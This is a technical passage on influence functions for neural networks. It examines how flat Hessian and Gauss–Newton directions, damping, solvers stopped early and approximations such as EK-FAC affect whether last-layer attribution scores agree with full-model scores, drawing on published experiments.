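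Errors in the Hessian also matter most in the flat directions. Computing the Hessian on a sample of the data, or approximating Hessian-vector products by differences between gradients, introduces error. An error of size 0.001 can move any eigenvalue by up to 0.001, which hardly changes an eigenvalue of 10 but makes an eigenvalue of 0.000001 impossible to tell from zero.

The number of flat directions can be ambiguous even when the spectrum is exact. Huang and colleagues computed the exact spectrum for a recurrent network with 4,611 parameters that had learned to store three bits. The eigenvalues fell across nine orders of magnitude without a gap, so the number of flat directions depended on the threshold they chose. Across their experiments, the threshold ranged from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³ of the largest eigenvalue. They used the Hessian of a loss that measures how far the outputs move from those of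 the trained network. At the trained parameters, this Hessian is the Gauss–Newton matrix for squared error, so the same ambiguity affects influence calculations, where the damping sets the threshold.

### Measuring a layer's share

A layer's share of a unit-length eigenvector is the sum of the squared entries that belong to that layer, so the shares of all layers add up to one. For a random direction, a layer's expected share equals its fraction of the parameters, which serves as the baseline. The head of a ResNet-18 with ten classes has 5,130 of the model's 11 million parameters, or about 0.05%. If a flat eigenvector had 1% of its squared length in the head, the head's share would be about 20 times the baseline, but the other 99% would still be in the body.

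The shares of all p eigenvectors in a layer add up to the layer's number of parameters. Subtracting the steep eigenvectors' total share from that number therefore gives the flat ones' total, so only the steep eigenvectors need to be computed. In the ResNet-18, even if the steep eigenvectors had no share in the head, the flat ones' average share there would be only about 0.05%.

These totals are more reliable than the layer shares of individual flat eigenvectors. When several eigenvectors have an eigenvalue of zero, any mixture of them is also such an eigenvector, so software returns an arbitrary set. The layer shares of each eigenvector depend on which set it returns, but each layer's total over the whole set does not.

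Lanczos can estimate a layer's share without finding individual flat eigenvectors. Start it from a random unit vector that is zero outside the layer. Each approximate eigenvalue θₖ then comes with a weight ωₖ, which estimates how much of the starting vector's squared length lies near that eigenvalue. Averaged over several starting vectors, the weights show how the layer's parameters divide between steep and flat directions. The same run estimates the average diagonal entry of the damped inverse Hessian in that layer:

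Σₖ ωₖ/(θₖ + δ).

If this average is close to 1/δ, most of the layer's directions are flat relative to the damping δ.

The inverse Hessian's diagonal entries can be much larger for the head than for the body even when the subset score is wrong. In the earlier model with an angle of 0.1 radian and eigenvalues of 0.01 and 1, the entries are 99.0 for the head and 2.0 for the body, but subset influence is only half the full-model value. Comparing the head's entry with K⁻¹, which is 50.3, reveals the error, because the two would be equal if the head and body were uncoupled. In a real network, though, some of the difference can come from flat directions that have no effect on influence.

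### Rescaling a ReLU unit

Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by 1.01 and dividing its outgoing weights by 1.01 leaves the network's function unchanged. To first order, this moves the parameters along

(w, −v),

where w contains the incoming weights and bias and v contains the outgoing weights. For a unit in the last hidden layer, w belongs to the body and v to the head. The share of this direction in the head is ‖v‖²/(‖w‖² + ‖v‖²), so unless one of the two is close to zero, the direction crosses layers.

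Moving along this direction leaves the outputs unchanged for every input, so the gradient of any loss on any example is perpendicular to it. This includes the query and training gradients, so the direction's term in the influence sum is zero, with or without damping. Each such unit adds a flat direction that violates eigenvector alignment but contributes nothing to full-model influence.

Some other harmless flat directions lie entirely in the head. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2026) proves that the Hessian of a network with cross-entropy loss and two outputs has at least h + 1 zero eigenvalues, where h is the number of features entering the final layer. Cross-entropy depends only on the differences between outputs, so adding the same vector to the weights of both outputs, and the same number to both biases, leaves the loss unchanged. These directions take up half the head's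 dimensions, so K has no inverse without damping or a penalty on the weights. They satisfy eigenvector alignment perfectly and are just as irrelevant to influence.

Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*, point out that the Gauss–Newton matrix has a zero eigenvalue along a rescaling direction at any point in training, while the Hessian is only certain to have one where the gradient of the average loss is zero. If training stopped early, the Hessian can therefore have some curvature along this direction, or mix it with other directions, even though rescaling leaves the function unchanged.

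### Nearly flat directions matter more

Kühn and Rosenow argue that most of the small, non-zero eigenvalues have a similar origin. In a network without activation functions, the next layer can undo any invertible change to one layer's outputs, so each such change gives a flat direction. In a ReLU network, only the rescalings remain exactly flat, and the other directions gain a little curvature.

They tested this on a two-layer network with 20 inputs, 20 hidden units and 3 outputs, which has 460 weights. The linear version has 400 zero eigenvalues. Their construction of the eigenvectors implies that 340 of these flat directions can be placed wholly in the first layer, while the other 60 combine both layers. With ReLU, 20 directions stay exactly flat, 377 are nearly flat and 63 are steep. The nearly flat eigenvectors lie almost entirely within the space spanned by the linear version's 400 flat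 directions.

The 377 nearly flat directions matter for influence because gradients usually have small components along them. As the previous section showed, every eigenvector with a non-zero eigenvalue contributes equally to average self-influence without damping and when the labels come from the model's own predictions. With random noise added to this network's labels, the nearly flat directions would account for 377/440, or about 86%, of average self-influence.

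Kühn and Rosenow also trained a three-layer ReLU network with 410,880 parameters on CIFAR-10, but could compute only the 5,000 steepest eigenvectors. The linear version predicted 900 high-curvature directions, and the 5,000 eigenvectors covered about 95% of the space those directions span. The remaining 400,000 or so eigenvectors share the other 5%, so on average they must lie almost entirely in the space that is flat for the linear version.

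This is strong evidence about where the flat directions come from, although the network's test accuracy was only 53% and Kühn and Rosenow rescaled the inputs to make the separation clearer. It doesn't show how much of each flat eigenvector lies in the final layer. That layer has only 1,280 weights, so by the counting argument its average share of the 400,000 flat eigenvectors must be below 0.4%.

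### Null directions of the Gauss–Newton matrix

The ResNet-18 has millions of null directions, which are eigenvectors with an eigenvalue of zero, because it has far more parameters than training outputs. To see why training gradients have no component along them, let u be a null direction. Then

0 = uᵀGu = (1/n) Σⱼ (Jⱼu)ᵀCⱼ(Jⱼu).

No term in the sum can be negative, so every term is zero. With squared error, this means Jⱼu = 0, so moving along u changes no training output to first order. Each training example's gradient is Jⱼᵀ times the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs, so its component along u is also zero. With cross-entropy, moving along u may shift all the outputs for an example equally, but this doesn't change the loss, so the gradient's component along u is still zero.

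A query outside the training set can still have a gradient component along u. Huang and colleagues moved their recurrent networks a long way through flat directions with nearly the same outputs on the original task. One of the resulting networks was less robust when they disturbed its internal state, and another lost its memories over longer delays. Null directions can therefore affect behaviour on unusual queries, but they contribute nothing to the influence of a training example, because its gradient has no component along them.

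This protection disappears if the matrix comes from only part of the training data. Suppose someone estimates G from 1,000 images and scores all 50,000. The other 49,000 images weren't used to estimate G, so their gradients can have components along its null directions. With a damping of 0.01, the calculation multiplies those components by 100. The same problem arises when estimating the effect of adding a new example. If the null directions lie mostly in the body, the full-model score may be less reliable than the final-layer score, and a large gap between them could reflect a poor estimate of G.

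### What weight decay changes

*Hessian Eigenvectors and Principal Component Analysis of Neural Network Weight Matrices* (Haink, 2023) notes that weight decay with a penalty of λ‖θ‖² adds 2λ to every Hessian eigenvalue. Weight decay also adds 2λ to every eigenvalue of the Gauss–Newton matrix, so its null directions now have an eigenvalue of 2λ and the matrix is invertible. Removing an example removes its loss but not the penalty, so the training gradient still has no component along these directions, and they still contribute nothing to the example's influence.

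Weight decay also changes the parameters that training reaches. Among the rescalings of a ReLU unit, the penalty is smallest when the incoming and outgoing weights have the same norm. If the penalty covers the bias, the rescaling direction at a minimum of the penalised loss therefore has exactly half its squared length in each layer. Units in the last hidden layer then have flat directions at 45 degrees to both the head and the body. Training with weight decay can make eigenvector alignment worse without affecting influence.

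The Hessian's curvature along this direction is 4λ rather than 2λ, because the loss on the data contributes another 2λ at the new minimum. *Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (2026) finds the corresponding pattern in deep linear networks, where directions that change the penalty gain a curvature of four times the penalty's strength, while rotations between adjacent layers stay completely flat. Weight decay guarantees that the Gauss–Newton matrix is invertible, but it doesn't guarantee this for the Hessian.

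### Layerwise measurements on trained networks

Haink measured how much of each eigenvector lay in each layer of a small network. The network had layers of 50, 50 and 10 units, with about 42,000 parameters, and classified MNIST digits with 98.2% accuracy. Most eigenvectors with small eigenvalues were mainly in the first layer, while those with the largest eigenvalues had a larger share in the later layers. Haink suggests that gradients shrink as they pass back through the network, leaving the early layers with less curvature.

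This is the reverse of eigenvalue dominance, which requires the flattest directions to be in the final layer. But the first layer has 92.8% of the parameters and the final layer has 1.2%, so we would expect a large share of the flat directions to be in the first layer by chance. The result comes from one small network, and the shares expected by chance would be different in a model with a much larger final layer, such as a language model with a big vocabulary.

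Most other layerwise evidence concerns steep directions. Haink also compared the eigenvectors of the middle layer's Hessian block with those of the full Hessian. For the largest eigenvalues, they pointed in similar but not identical directions. This supports using a layer's block to find steep directions, but not using the head's block to find flat ones. The head's block, like the body's, misses directions that are flat only when the head and body move together.

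In *SANE*, Wang and Roberts (2023) computed Hessians for the last one, two or three layers of networks trained on two small synthetic tasks. With the output layer alone, the largest eigenvalue was low and the summary measures were uninformative. Including more layers brought them closer to the full-network values. Still, moving the parameters along the output layer's steepest eigenvectors changed similar parts of the predictions.

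They then used a modified AlexNet on CIFAR-10, where the last one, two and three layers contained 0.2%, 9.7% and 86.5% of the parameters. In models stopped early, the effective number of parameters computed from these layers correlated with validation loss at 0.92, 0.94 and 0.92, so the output layer was enough to compare models by this measure. But the measure gives one number per model, and that number depends mainly on the larger eigenvalues, whereas influence functions are used to rank individual examples within one model.

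*Feature Learning and Signal Propagation in Deep Neural Networks* (Lou, Mingard and colleagues, 2022) compared how much of the top 100 eigenvectors of a matrix E lay in layers 1, 7 and 10 of a ten-layer fully connected network on CIFAR-10. E is the part of the Hessian that the Gauss–Newton matrix omits, and the paper ranked its eigenvalues by absolute size. Early in training, when the network's features were changing fastest, the eigenvectors were more concentrated in layer 7 than in the first or last layer. This is a reason not to assume that curvature always increases towards the output, but it can't be used to locate the flat directions of a converged Gauss–Newton matrix.

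Gradients also seem to align more with steep directions than with flat ones. In *Unveiling the Hessian's Connection to the Decision Boundary*, Sabanayagam, Behrens and colleagues (2023) computed exact Hessians for networks with around 100,000 parameters. For each training example, they took the loss gradient with the predicted class as the label and measured its cosine similarity with every eigenvector. In networks trained normally on the digits 0, 1 and 7, only about 3.7% of eigenvectors had an average absolute similarity above roughly 0.01.

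A similarity below 0.01 can still matter after division by a small eigenvalue. Suppose a gradient of length one has a component of 0.9 along an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1, and a component of 0.005 along another with eigenvalue 10⁻⁶. Their contributions to self-influence, before dividing by n, are 0.81 and 25. With a damping of 0.001, they become 0.81 and 0.025, so the flat direction's share of their sum falls from about 97% to about 3%.

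## Setting the damping and deciding which eigenvectors to keep

The damping of 0.001 in the last example was arbitrary, but it determined which eigenvectors counted. Changing the damping can also make subset and full-model influence agree or disagree, even if the network stays the same.

### What damping does to each eigenvector

The table gives an eigenvector's multiplier in the influence sum, 1/(λ + δ), which is never more than 1/δ for the Gauss–Newton matrix.

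| Eigenvalue | δ = 0.0001 | δ = 0.01 | δ = 1 | δ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.0999 | 0.0909 | 0.00909 |
| 0.1 | 9.99 | 9.09 | 0.909 | 0.00999 |
| 0.001 | 909 | 90.9 | 0.999 | 0.0100 |

The flattest direction has about 9,000 times the weight of the steepest in the first column and 1.1 times in the last. Once δ is well above every eigenvalue, the damped inverse is close to the identity matrix divided by δ, so the score is approximately the dot product of the two gradients divided by δn.

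*Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions* multiplies the damped score by δ. Each eigenvector's contribution to the gradient dot product is then multiplied by δ/(λ + δ), where λ is its eigenvalue. This factor is near zero when λ is much larger than δ and near one when λ is much smaller. Apart from the constant factor δ, a damped score is therefore a gradient dot product with the high-curvature directions mostly removed.

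The same paper uses a damping of 5 for its examples. It estimates that the Gauss–Newton eigenvalues of a ResNet-18 add up to about 14,500. Since none of the 11 million eigenvalues is negative, at most 2,900 can be larger than 5. In all the other directions, the multiplier is within a factor of two of the one a dot product would apply. The directions with eigenvalues above 5 can still matter a great deal, because gradients tend to have large components there. The section on eigenvalue dominance describes a comparison of paraphrased sentences that used the same damping on a language model. The scores there still differed from plain gradient similarity.

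### Damping can open or close the gap

The two-layer model y = w·u·x, with w as the head and u as the body, gave identical subset and full-model scores without damping. Suppose now that u² = 0.1, w² = 0.9 and the inputs have a mean square of 1. The head's curvature is u² = 0.1, and the full matrix has one non-zero eigenvalue, u² + w² = 1. A damping of 0.1 multiplies the two scores by different factors:

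- subset influence: 0.1/(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.50
- full-model influence: 1/(1 + 0.1) = 0.91

Subset influence is now 55% of full-model influence. Setting u² = w² = 0.3 changes the factors to 0.75 and 0.86 without changing any prediction. Damped scores depend on how a network divides its scale between layers, whereas the undamped scores here do not.

In this model the factor is the same for every training example, so damping doesn't change the ranking. The head's factor can differ between examples if the network has a second path for a second, uncorrelated input, with u² = 0.9 and w² = 0.1. The head's factor for that path is 0.90, while the full-model factor is still 0.91. If one training example scores 1.0 through the first path without damping and another scores 0.8 through the second, damped subset influence is 0.50 for the first example and 0.72 for the second. Damped full-model influence is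 0.91 and 0.73, which ranks the two examples in the opposite order.

Using less damping for the head can correct this for one path at a time. In the first path, the head has a tenth of the eigenvector's squared length, so a tenth of the damping (0.01) would bring its factor back to 0.91. *Bayesian Deep Learning via Subnetwork Inference* scales its equivalent of damping by the fraction of weights in the subset. That fraction is a half here, which would give a factor of 0.67.

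Damping can also have the opposite effect. The narrow-valley model from the section on eigenvalue dominance has a flat direction 0.1 radian from the head's axis, eigenvalues of 0.01 and 10, and two gradients with no body component. The table shows subset influence as a percentage of full-model influence in both models.

| Damping | Narrow valley | y = w·u·x, with u² = 0.1 and w² = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
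| 0 | 9% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 17% | 92% |
| 0.1 | 53% | 55% |
| 1 | 92% | 18% |
| 10 | 99.5% | 11% |

With heavy damping, changes in the head no longer offset changes in the body, so the leftover gradients become the body's ordinary gradients. The percentage then approaches the head's share of the gradient dot product, which is 100% in the valley and 10% in the two-layer model. A close match in the valley at a damping of 1 would not show whether the scores match at 0.01. Anyone comparing subset and full-model scores should therefore use the same damping for both and repeat the comparison at several values, perhaps a factor of ten apart.

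### A solver that stops early adds its own damping

The damping that someone types into the code may not be the damping they get. For a large network, full-model influence usually relies on an iterative solver that approximates x = (G + δI)⁻¹q by repeating

x ← x − α[(G + δI)x − q],

where α is the step size. Starting from zero, J steps produce the first J terms of a Neumann series, which is the matrix version of a geometric series. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, these terms add up to a multiplier of

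[1 − (1 − α(λ + δ))ᴶ]/(λ + δ).

If αJ(λ + δ) is large, the power vanishes and the multiplier is the intended 1/(λ + δ). If αJ(λ + δ) is small, the power is approximately 1 − αJ(λ + δ), and the multiplier is about αJ whatever the eigenvalue. A damping of 1/(αJ) would impose the same cap, so *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* approximates the stopped solver by

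1/(λ + δ + 1/(αJ)).

With a step size of 0.01 and 1,000 steps, the implicit damping is 1/(0.01 × 1,000) = 0.1. If the intended damping is 0.0001, a direction with curvature 0.001 should have a multiplier of about 909, but it gets about 10. Getting within 10% of the right value would take around 209,000 steps. Larger steps would help, but the solver can diverge unless the step size α stays below 1/(λ + δ), where λ is the curvature of the steepest direction in the network and δ is the intended damping. Many public implementations start from the query gradient instead of zero, so if they stop very early, the result is close to a plain dot product of gradients.

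This is a particular problem when checking a last-layer score against the full model, because the head's matrix is small enough to invert exactly, so only the full-model score has the extra damping. In the narrow valley with a damping of 0.0001, exact subset influence is 9.1 and the correct full-model score is 98. A full-model solver that takes 1,000 steps of 0.01 returns 9.4, so the two scores wrongly appear to agree.

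*Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions* replaces trial and error with settings based on two properties of the Gauss–Newton matrix, its largest eigenvalue and its trace (the sum of its eigenvalues). Products of the matrix with random vectors are enough to estimate both. The settings are for LiSSA, a version of the solver above that uses a fresh random batch of data at each step:

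- The step size should be one divided by the sum of the largest eigenvalue and the damping.
- The batch size should be at least about twice the trace divided by the largest eigenvalue.
- The number of steps should be about 2/(αδ).

These are some of the recommended values for a damping of 5. For the language models, the batch size counts tokens.

| Model | Largest eigenvalue | Step size | Minimum batch size | Minimum steps |
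|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 270 | 0.003 | 100 | 150 |
| OPT, 1.3 billion parameters | 780 | 0.001 | 30 | 500 |
| Llama 1, 7 billion parameters | 1,600 | 0.0005 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 5,600 | 0.0002 | 200 | 2,000 |

Batch size matters because a small batch can be much steeper in some direction than the whole dataset, so a step that is safe on average can overshoot. On the ResNet-18, scores from batches of 10 converged more slowly than scores from batches of 100, even after averaging ten runs.

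After 2/(αδ) steps, the flattest directions have reached about 86% of their intended weight, which is enough for most purposes. But the number of steps is proportional to the largest eigenvalue divided by the damping δ. With a damping of 0.01 instead of 5, the ResNet-18 would need about 54,000 steps per query. Heavy damping makes the calculation practical, but that is little reason to believe the result is correct.

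The same paper compared its converged scores with the PBRF on ResNets. Many scores matched, and many others were too close to zero to tell whether they did. For some training images, the score and the PBRF value were both large but disagreed, probably because fine-tuning had moved the network too far for a quadratic approximation to hold, which a better solver can't fix.

### Taking the damping from the training run

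Training also takes a finite number of small steps, so the same formula suggests a damping of 1/(ηK) for a network trained for K steps with learning rate η. The network has had little time to converge along directions with curvature below this value. SOURCE, which estimates an example's influence by approximating its effect throughout training, divides training into segments and computes this damping value for each.

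*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* uses the average of the segment values as the damping for ordinary influence functions. Its MNIST network trained for three segments of 640 steps each, with an effective learning rate of 0.3 including momentum, so the damping was 1/(0.3 × 640), or about 0.0052. The damping was 0.10 for a network trained for only three epochs on partly random labels, and 0.011 for a fine-tuned GPT-2.

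This rule is the best motivated here, because the damping represents something that happened to the model. It also helps interpret the 0.50 and 0.91 in the two-layer example. When u is small, the output responds weakly to the head, so a head that trains alone learns slowly. If both layers train for the same number of steps, the model adjusts further to a removed example than if the head trains alone. The damped subset score therefore reasonably estimates the effect of briefly retraining the head with the body frozen, but it is a poor estimate of the effect of briefly retraining both layers.

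The rule assumes ordinary gradient descent. Adam and similar optimisers rescale each parameter's step, so a single damping value for all parameters suits these optimisers less well.

### EK-FAC sets the coupling to zero

Many large-scale calculations avoid the iterative solver by approximating the matrix, most commonly with EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). EK-FAC replaces the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, then makes three further simplifications.

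First, EK-FAC discards every block between layers. Second, it simplifies each layer's own block. The gradient with respect to a layer's weights is the product of two vectors, the activations entering the layer and the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output before the activation function. EK-FAC treats these vectors as independent, so it needs only two small matrices per layer. For a layer with 512 inputs and 256 outputs, ignoring biases, the exact block has about 17 billion entries and the two small matrices have about 330,000 in total. Third, it derives eigenvectors from the small matrices and uses the average squared gradient along each one as its eigenvalue. The older K-FAC method instead multiplies the small matrices' eigenvalues together.

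Discarding the blocks between layers sets the coupling A to zero. The full EK-FAC score is then the sum of each layer's separate score, and the last-layer EK-FAC score is one of the terms. Comparing the two can show how much influence the other layers have by themselves, but not any error from ignoring the coupling, because both scores ignore it.

The sum of the layers' scores can also be too large. In y = w·u·x without damping, either layer could make the whole correction alone, so each layer's score equals the correct full-model score and the sum is twice that. With ten layers of one weight each, the sum would be ten times the correct score. With a damping of 0.1 and the earlier weights, the layers contribute 0.50 and 0.90, which add up to 1.40, while the full-model score is 0.91. Dividing by the sum makes the head appear to provide 36% of the full score, but its subset influence is actually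 55% of it.

*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* introduces a solver called ASTRA that restores the coupling. It multiplies each step of the iterative solver by the damped EK-FAC inverse:

x ← x − α(P + δI)⁻¹[(G + δI)x − q],

where P is the EK-FAC matrix. This makes the steps much longer in flat directions. One step from zero with α = 1 gives exactly the EK-FAC score, and further steps move towards the solution for the full Gauss–Newton matrix, including the blocks between layers. ASTRA usually converged within 200 steps, while the plain solver needed careful tuning of the step size and progressed slowly.

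The paper measured the LDS with 100 random halves of each training set and, for most datasets, 50 or 100 training runs per half. ASTRA scored higher than EK-FAC in almost every setting. It reached about 0.5 in many settings with one model, and often about 0.6 after averaging the scores of several models. The largest improvement was on a ResNet-9 trained on part of CIFAR-10, from 0.25 with EK-FAC to 0.6 with ASTRA. The paper describes the 0.6 as an averaged score but does not describe the 0.25 that way, so averaging may account for some of the difference.

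We can't attribute that result to coupling alone, because EK-FAC makes two more assumptions for convolutional layers about how activations and gradients vary across an image, and ASTRA also corrects the errors these cause. On FashionMNIST, the benefit of a better solver became much clearer after averaging over models, which suggests that randomness in training had obscured it.

### Which approximation costs the most

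Hong and colleagues isolated the effect of each of these simplifications in networks small enough to compute the exact Hessian. They trained tanh networks on 1,617 handwritten digits of 8 × 8 pixels, then applied the simplifications one after another, measuring the LDS each time. They estimated the effects of retraining from about 5,000 training runs per setting. Better approximations generally gave a higher LDS.

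The table shows how much each simplification contributed to the total fall in LDS from the exact Hessian to K-FAC, for a network with eight hidden layers of 16 units. The last column gives each simplification's share of the total error in the inverse after 1,000 epochs.

| Simplification | LDS loss, 10 epochs | LDS loss, 100 epochs | LDS loss, 1,000 epochs | Inverse error, 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
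| Hessian to Gauss–Newton | 72% | 19% | 5% | 0.04% |
| Discarding blocks between layers | 13% | 26% | 47% | 8% |
| Exact layer blocks to EK-FAC | −2% | 30% | 9% | 51% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 18% | 24% | 39% | 41% |

K-FAC's inaccurate eigenvalues cause most of the error in most of Hong and colleagues' settings, but the LDS results don't support their conclusion that the eigenvalues also cause most of the loss in attribution quality. In the network that trained longest, discarding the coupling caused only 8% of the error in the inverse but nearly half of the fall in LDS. An approximation that adds little numerical error can therefore still affect the directions that matter for attribution.

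These percentages are shares of a total that was smaller after long training, so the 47% may represent a modest loss. The coupling's share also varied a lot in shallow networks, from 9% with one hidden layer of 16 units to 47% with 32 units. Still, the results are a reason to doubt any claim that the coupling is harmless because the off-diagonal blocks are small. They may also understate the effect of flat directions, because Hong and colleagues used no damping and discarded every eigenvalue smaller than 0.0001 in absolute value.

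### Sampling instead of inverting

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid both the inverse and the layer blocks. Starting from the trained parameters, they take gradient steps with added random noise, so the parameters move around the nearby low-loss region. They record the loss on each training example and query along the way. If the losses on a training example and a query tend to rise and fall together, training on that example should help the model on that query. Their score, the local Bayesian influence function, is the negative covariance between the two losses.

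A penalty of (γ/2)‖θ − θ̂‖² keeps the parameters from wandering too far. If the loss is quadratic near θ̂, the parameters' covariance matrix is

(nH + γI)⁻¹ = (1/n)(H + (γ/n)I)⁻¹.

To first order, the covariance of the two losses is therefore the damped influence function, with a damping of γ/n. For example, γ = 500 with 50,000 training examples gives a damping of 0.01. Kreer and colleagues also multiply the training loss by a constant β, which changes the damping to γ/(βn), so β and n are needed to interpret a value of γ.

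A short run adds implicit damping here too. In the quadratic case, let h = βnλ + γ be the total curvature along an eigenvector. After t steps of size ε from the trained parameters, the variance along it is roughly

(1 − exp(−εht))/h.

This has the same form as the stopped solver, with a cap of εt in flat directions. Sampling only the head could again give different effective damping from sampling the whole network, because the whole network has flatter directions that take longer to explore.

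For a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, the method's LDS was about the same as EK-FAC's, slightly higher with small sets of training examples and slightly lower with large ones. It did worse than EK-FAC on a fine-tuned language model with 14 million parameters, which Kreer and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of sampling for that model. The method is a useful check on EK-FAC because it includes the coupling between the layers it samples, but it shouldn't serve as the reference until longer runs give the same scores.

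### The case for discarding flat directions

Damping reduces the weight of flat directions gradually. Schioppa and colleagues remove them altogether. They use Arnoldi iteration to find the eigenvalues with the largest absolute values and compute influence from those alone. This is fast, and they argue that the small eigenvalues add noise.

Suppose the estimated Hessian is H + N, where N is random error with an average of zero. The correct vector is x = H⁻¹q, and the estimate x̂ solves (H + N)x̂ = q. Ignoring the product of two small errors, x̂ − x ≈ −H⁻¹Nx. Along an eigenvector uᵢ, the variance of the estimate is then

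Var(uᵢ·Nx)/λᵢ².

If the error is equally large in every direction, an eigenvalue ten times smaller means a hundred times the variance.

The weak point is the assumption about the error. A Gauss–Newton matrix estimated from m random examples has little noise along a flat direction, because gradients have small components there. If gradients are roughly normally distributed, Var(uᵢ·Nx) is proportional to λᵢ/m, and the variance of the estimate grows as 1/λᵢ. The squared size of the correct value typically grows at the same rate, so flat directions needn't be noisier relative to their signal. But Schioppa and colleagues use the Hessian, which is the Gauss–Newton matrix plus a remaining part E. The noise in E has no such relationship to curvature, so their assumption is more plausible for the Hessian.

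They also show that discarding all but the k largest eigenvalues changes the quadratic that influence functions minimise by at most ½|λₖ₊₁|‖θ‖², where θ is the change in the parameters. This bound can be large even when λₖ₊₁ is small, because the influence solution moves a distance proportional to 1/λ along a flat direction (one with a small eigenvalue λ), which can make ‖θ‖² very large. The bound also doesn't limit the error in the influence score. An error of size ε along a flat eigenvector barely changes the quadratic, but it changes the score by ε times the query's slope along that eigenvector, however small the eigenvalue is.

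Their experiments mostly test whether self-influence can find corrupted training data. For a convolutional network with about 3,000 parameters, keeping enough of the largest eigenvalues worked better than inverting the exact Hessian. They attribute this to the Hessian's eigenvalues close to zero. They then used a network with 800,000 parameters, trained on MNIST with a fifth of the labels randomised. The table gives the average precision, which is 100 if every mislabelled image ranks above every correctly labelled one.

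| Self-influence score | Average precision |
|---|---|
| 10 largest eigenvalues | 84.0 |
| 100 largest eigenvalues | 92.9 |
| 10 smallest eigenvalues, approximated | 91.9 |
| LiSSA, 10 steps | 95.0 |
| Gradient dot product | 94.0 |

The dot product, which ignores curvature, did better than either set of large eigenvalues. An example's dot product with itself is its squared gradient length, and mislabelled images tend to have long gradients, so results on this task are weak evidence about which eigenvectors to keep. The ten smallest eigenvalues did better than the ten largest, but Schioppa and colleagues found them with a 50-step solver. With so few steps, the solver gives nearly the same weight to all very flat directions, so the ten it returned may have been close to arbitrary.

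Curvature helped more in machine translation. In one test, the translations of 256 sentence pairs among 4,096 were shuffled, and influence scores were used to find the shuffled pairs. Scores computed with the 20 largest eigenvalues had an average precision of 54.4, against 28.0 for a method that uses 20 random directions to approximate the dot product. A score truncated to ten eigenvalues was also useful for filtering 100 million noisy sentence pairs. A model trained on the tenth with the lowest self-influence scored 30.8 on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, compared with 28.6 when the random directions were used to filter and 17.8 with all the data.

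### The case for keeping them

*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* tests whether flat directions help predict the results of retraining. The researchers trained networks with three hidden layers on 6,144 images from MNIST and from FashionMNIST, and used a damping of only 0.0001 so that flat directions would keep their weight. As the solver ran, they projected its current answer onto five nested sets of EK-FAC eigenvectors and computed the LDS for each set. The smallest set contained only eigenvectors with eigenvalues above 0.1, and each larger set lowered the threshold by a factor of ten, down to 0.00001.

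Keeping only the steep directions lowered the LDS substantially on both datasets. The steep directions converged first, and the LDS kept rising as the solver made progress in flatter ones. This is direct evidence that flat directions help to predict retraining, although it comes from two small networks and an arbitrary query. Each EK-FAC eigenvector lies within one layer, so the test doesn't cover flat directions that cross from the body into the head.

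The two sets of results are compatible. Schioppa and colleagues looked for corrupted examples, which often stand out by gradient size alone, whereas the LDS depends on getting the relative scores of ordinary examples right. They also inverted an undamped Hessian, which can have tiny or negative eigenvalues. The nested-sets experiment used a damped Gauss–Newton matrix, which has neither, and a solver that ran long enough for the flat directions to contribute.

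Suppose a direction's true curvature is 0.001, but different samples of data give estimates between 0.0005 and 0.0015. Without damping, the multiplier ranges from 667 to 2,000 around a correct value of 1,000. With a damping of 0.01, it ranges only from 87 to 95, but it is always about ten times too small. Discarding the direction sets the multiplier to zero. Light damping keeps most of the signal when the curvature estimate is good, but heavier damping or discarding the direction may predict retraining better when the estimate is poor.

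Truncation is riskier when checking a last-layer score against the full model. In the narrow valley, the undamped full-model influence is 99.0 and the last-layer score is 9.1. Keeping only the steep eigenvector gives a "full-model" score of 0.001, because almost all the influence comes from the flat one. The last-layer score would then seem thousands of times too large, although it is about eleven times too small.

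## Choosing the layers: evidence from image classifiers and language models

When computing influence over all of a model's parameters is impractical, researchers have to choose which layers to include. They usually choose the final layer because it is small and the loss is convex in its parameters when the other layers are fixed. Experiments on image classifiers and language models give reasons to doubt this choice, though most of them don't measure agreement with full-model influence.

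### Retraining only the head of an image classifier

At best, a last-layer score predicts the result of retraining only the head. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang measured how much this differs from retraining the whole network on CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training images in 100 classes.

They define the memorisation of a training image as how much less likely the network is to classify it correctly when the image is left out of training. Measuring this one image at a time would take millions of training runs, so they instead trained 4,000 ResNet50 networks, each on a random 70% of the images. About 2,800 networks saw any given image and 1,200 did not. The difference between the two groups' accuracy on that image estimates its memorisation, with a standard error below 0.02. The difference between their accuracy on a test image estimates the training image's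 influence on it.

As a shortcut, they then trained one ResNet50 on all the images, froze everything below its final layer, and trained 4,000 new linear heads on random 70% subsets. This cut training time by a factor of 720.

| Result | Whole network retrained | Only the head retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Training images with memorisation above 0.25 | 18,099 | 38 |
| Pairs of training and test images with influence above 0.15 | 1,015 | 457 |
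| Test accuracy | 72.3% | 75.8% |

The pairs in the first column also needed memorisation above 0.25. In most of them the two images look alike, and many of the pairs with the highest influence are near-duplicates. Most of the 457 pairs from the head-only test have no visible similarity. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because two separate sets of 2,000 full training runs shared about 82% of their pairs.

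The new heads did almost as well as the original network, which scored 75.9%, even though each was trained on only 70% of the images. The main caveat is that the frozen features came from training on every image, so they kept what the body had learned from the images that each head left out. Feldman and Zhang conclude that most memorisation happens in the features rather than the final layer.

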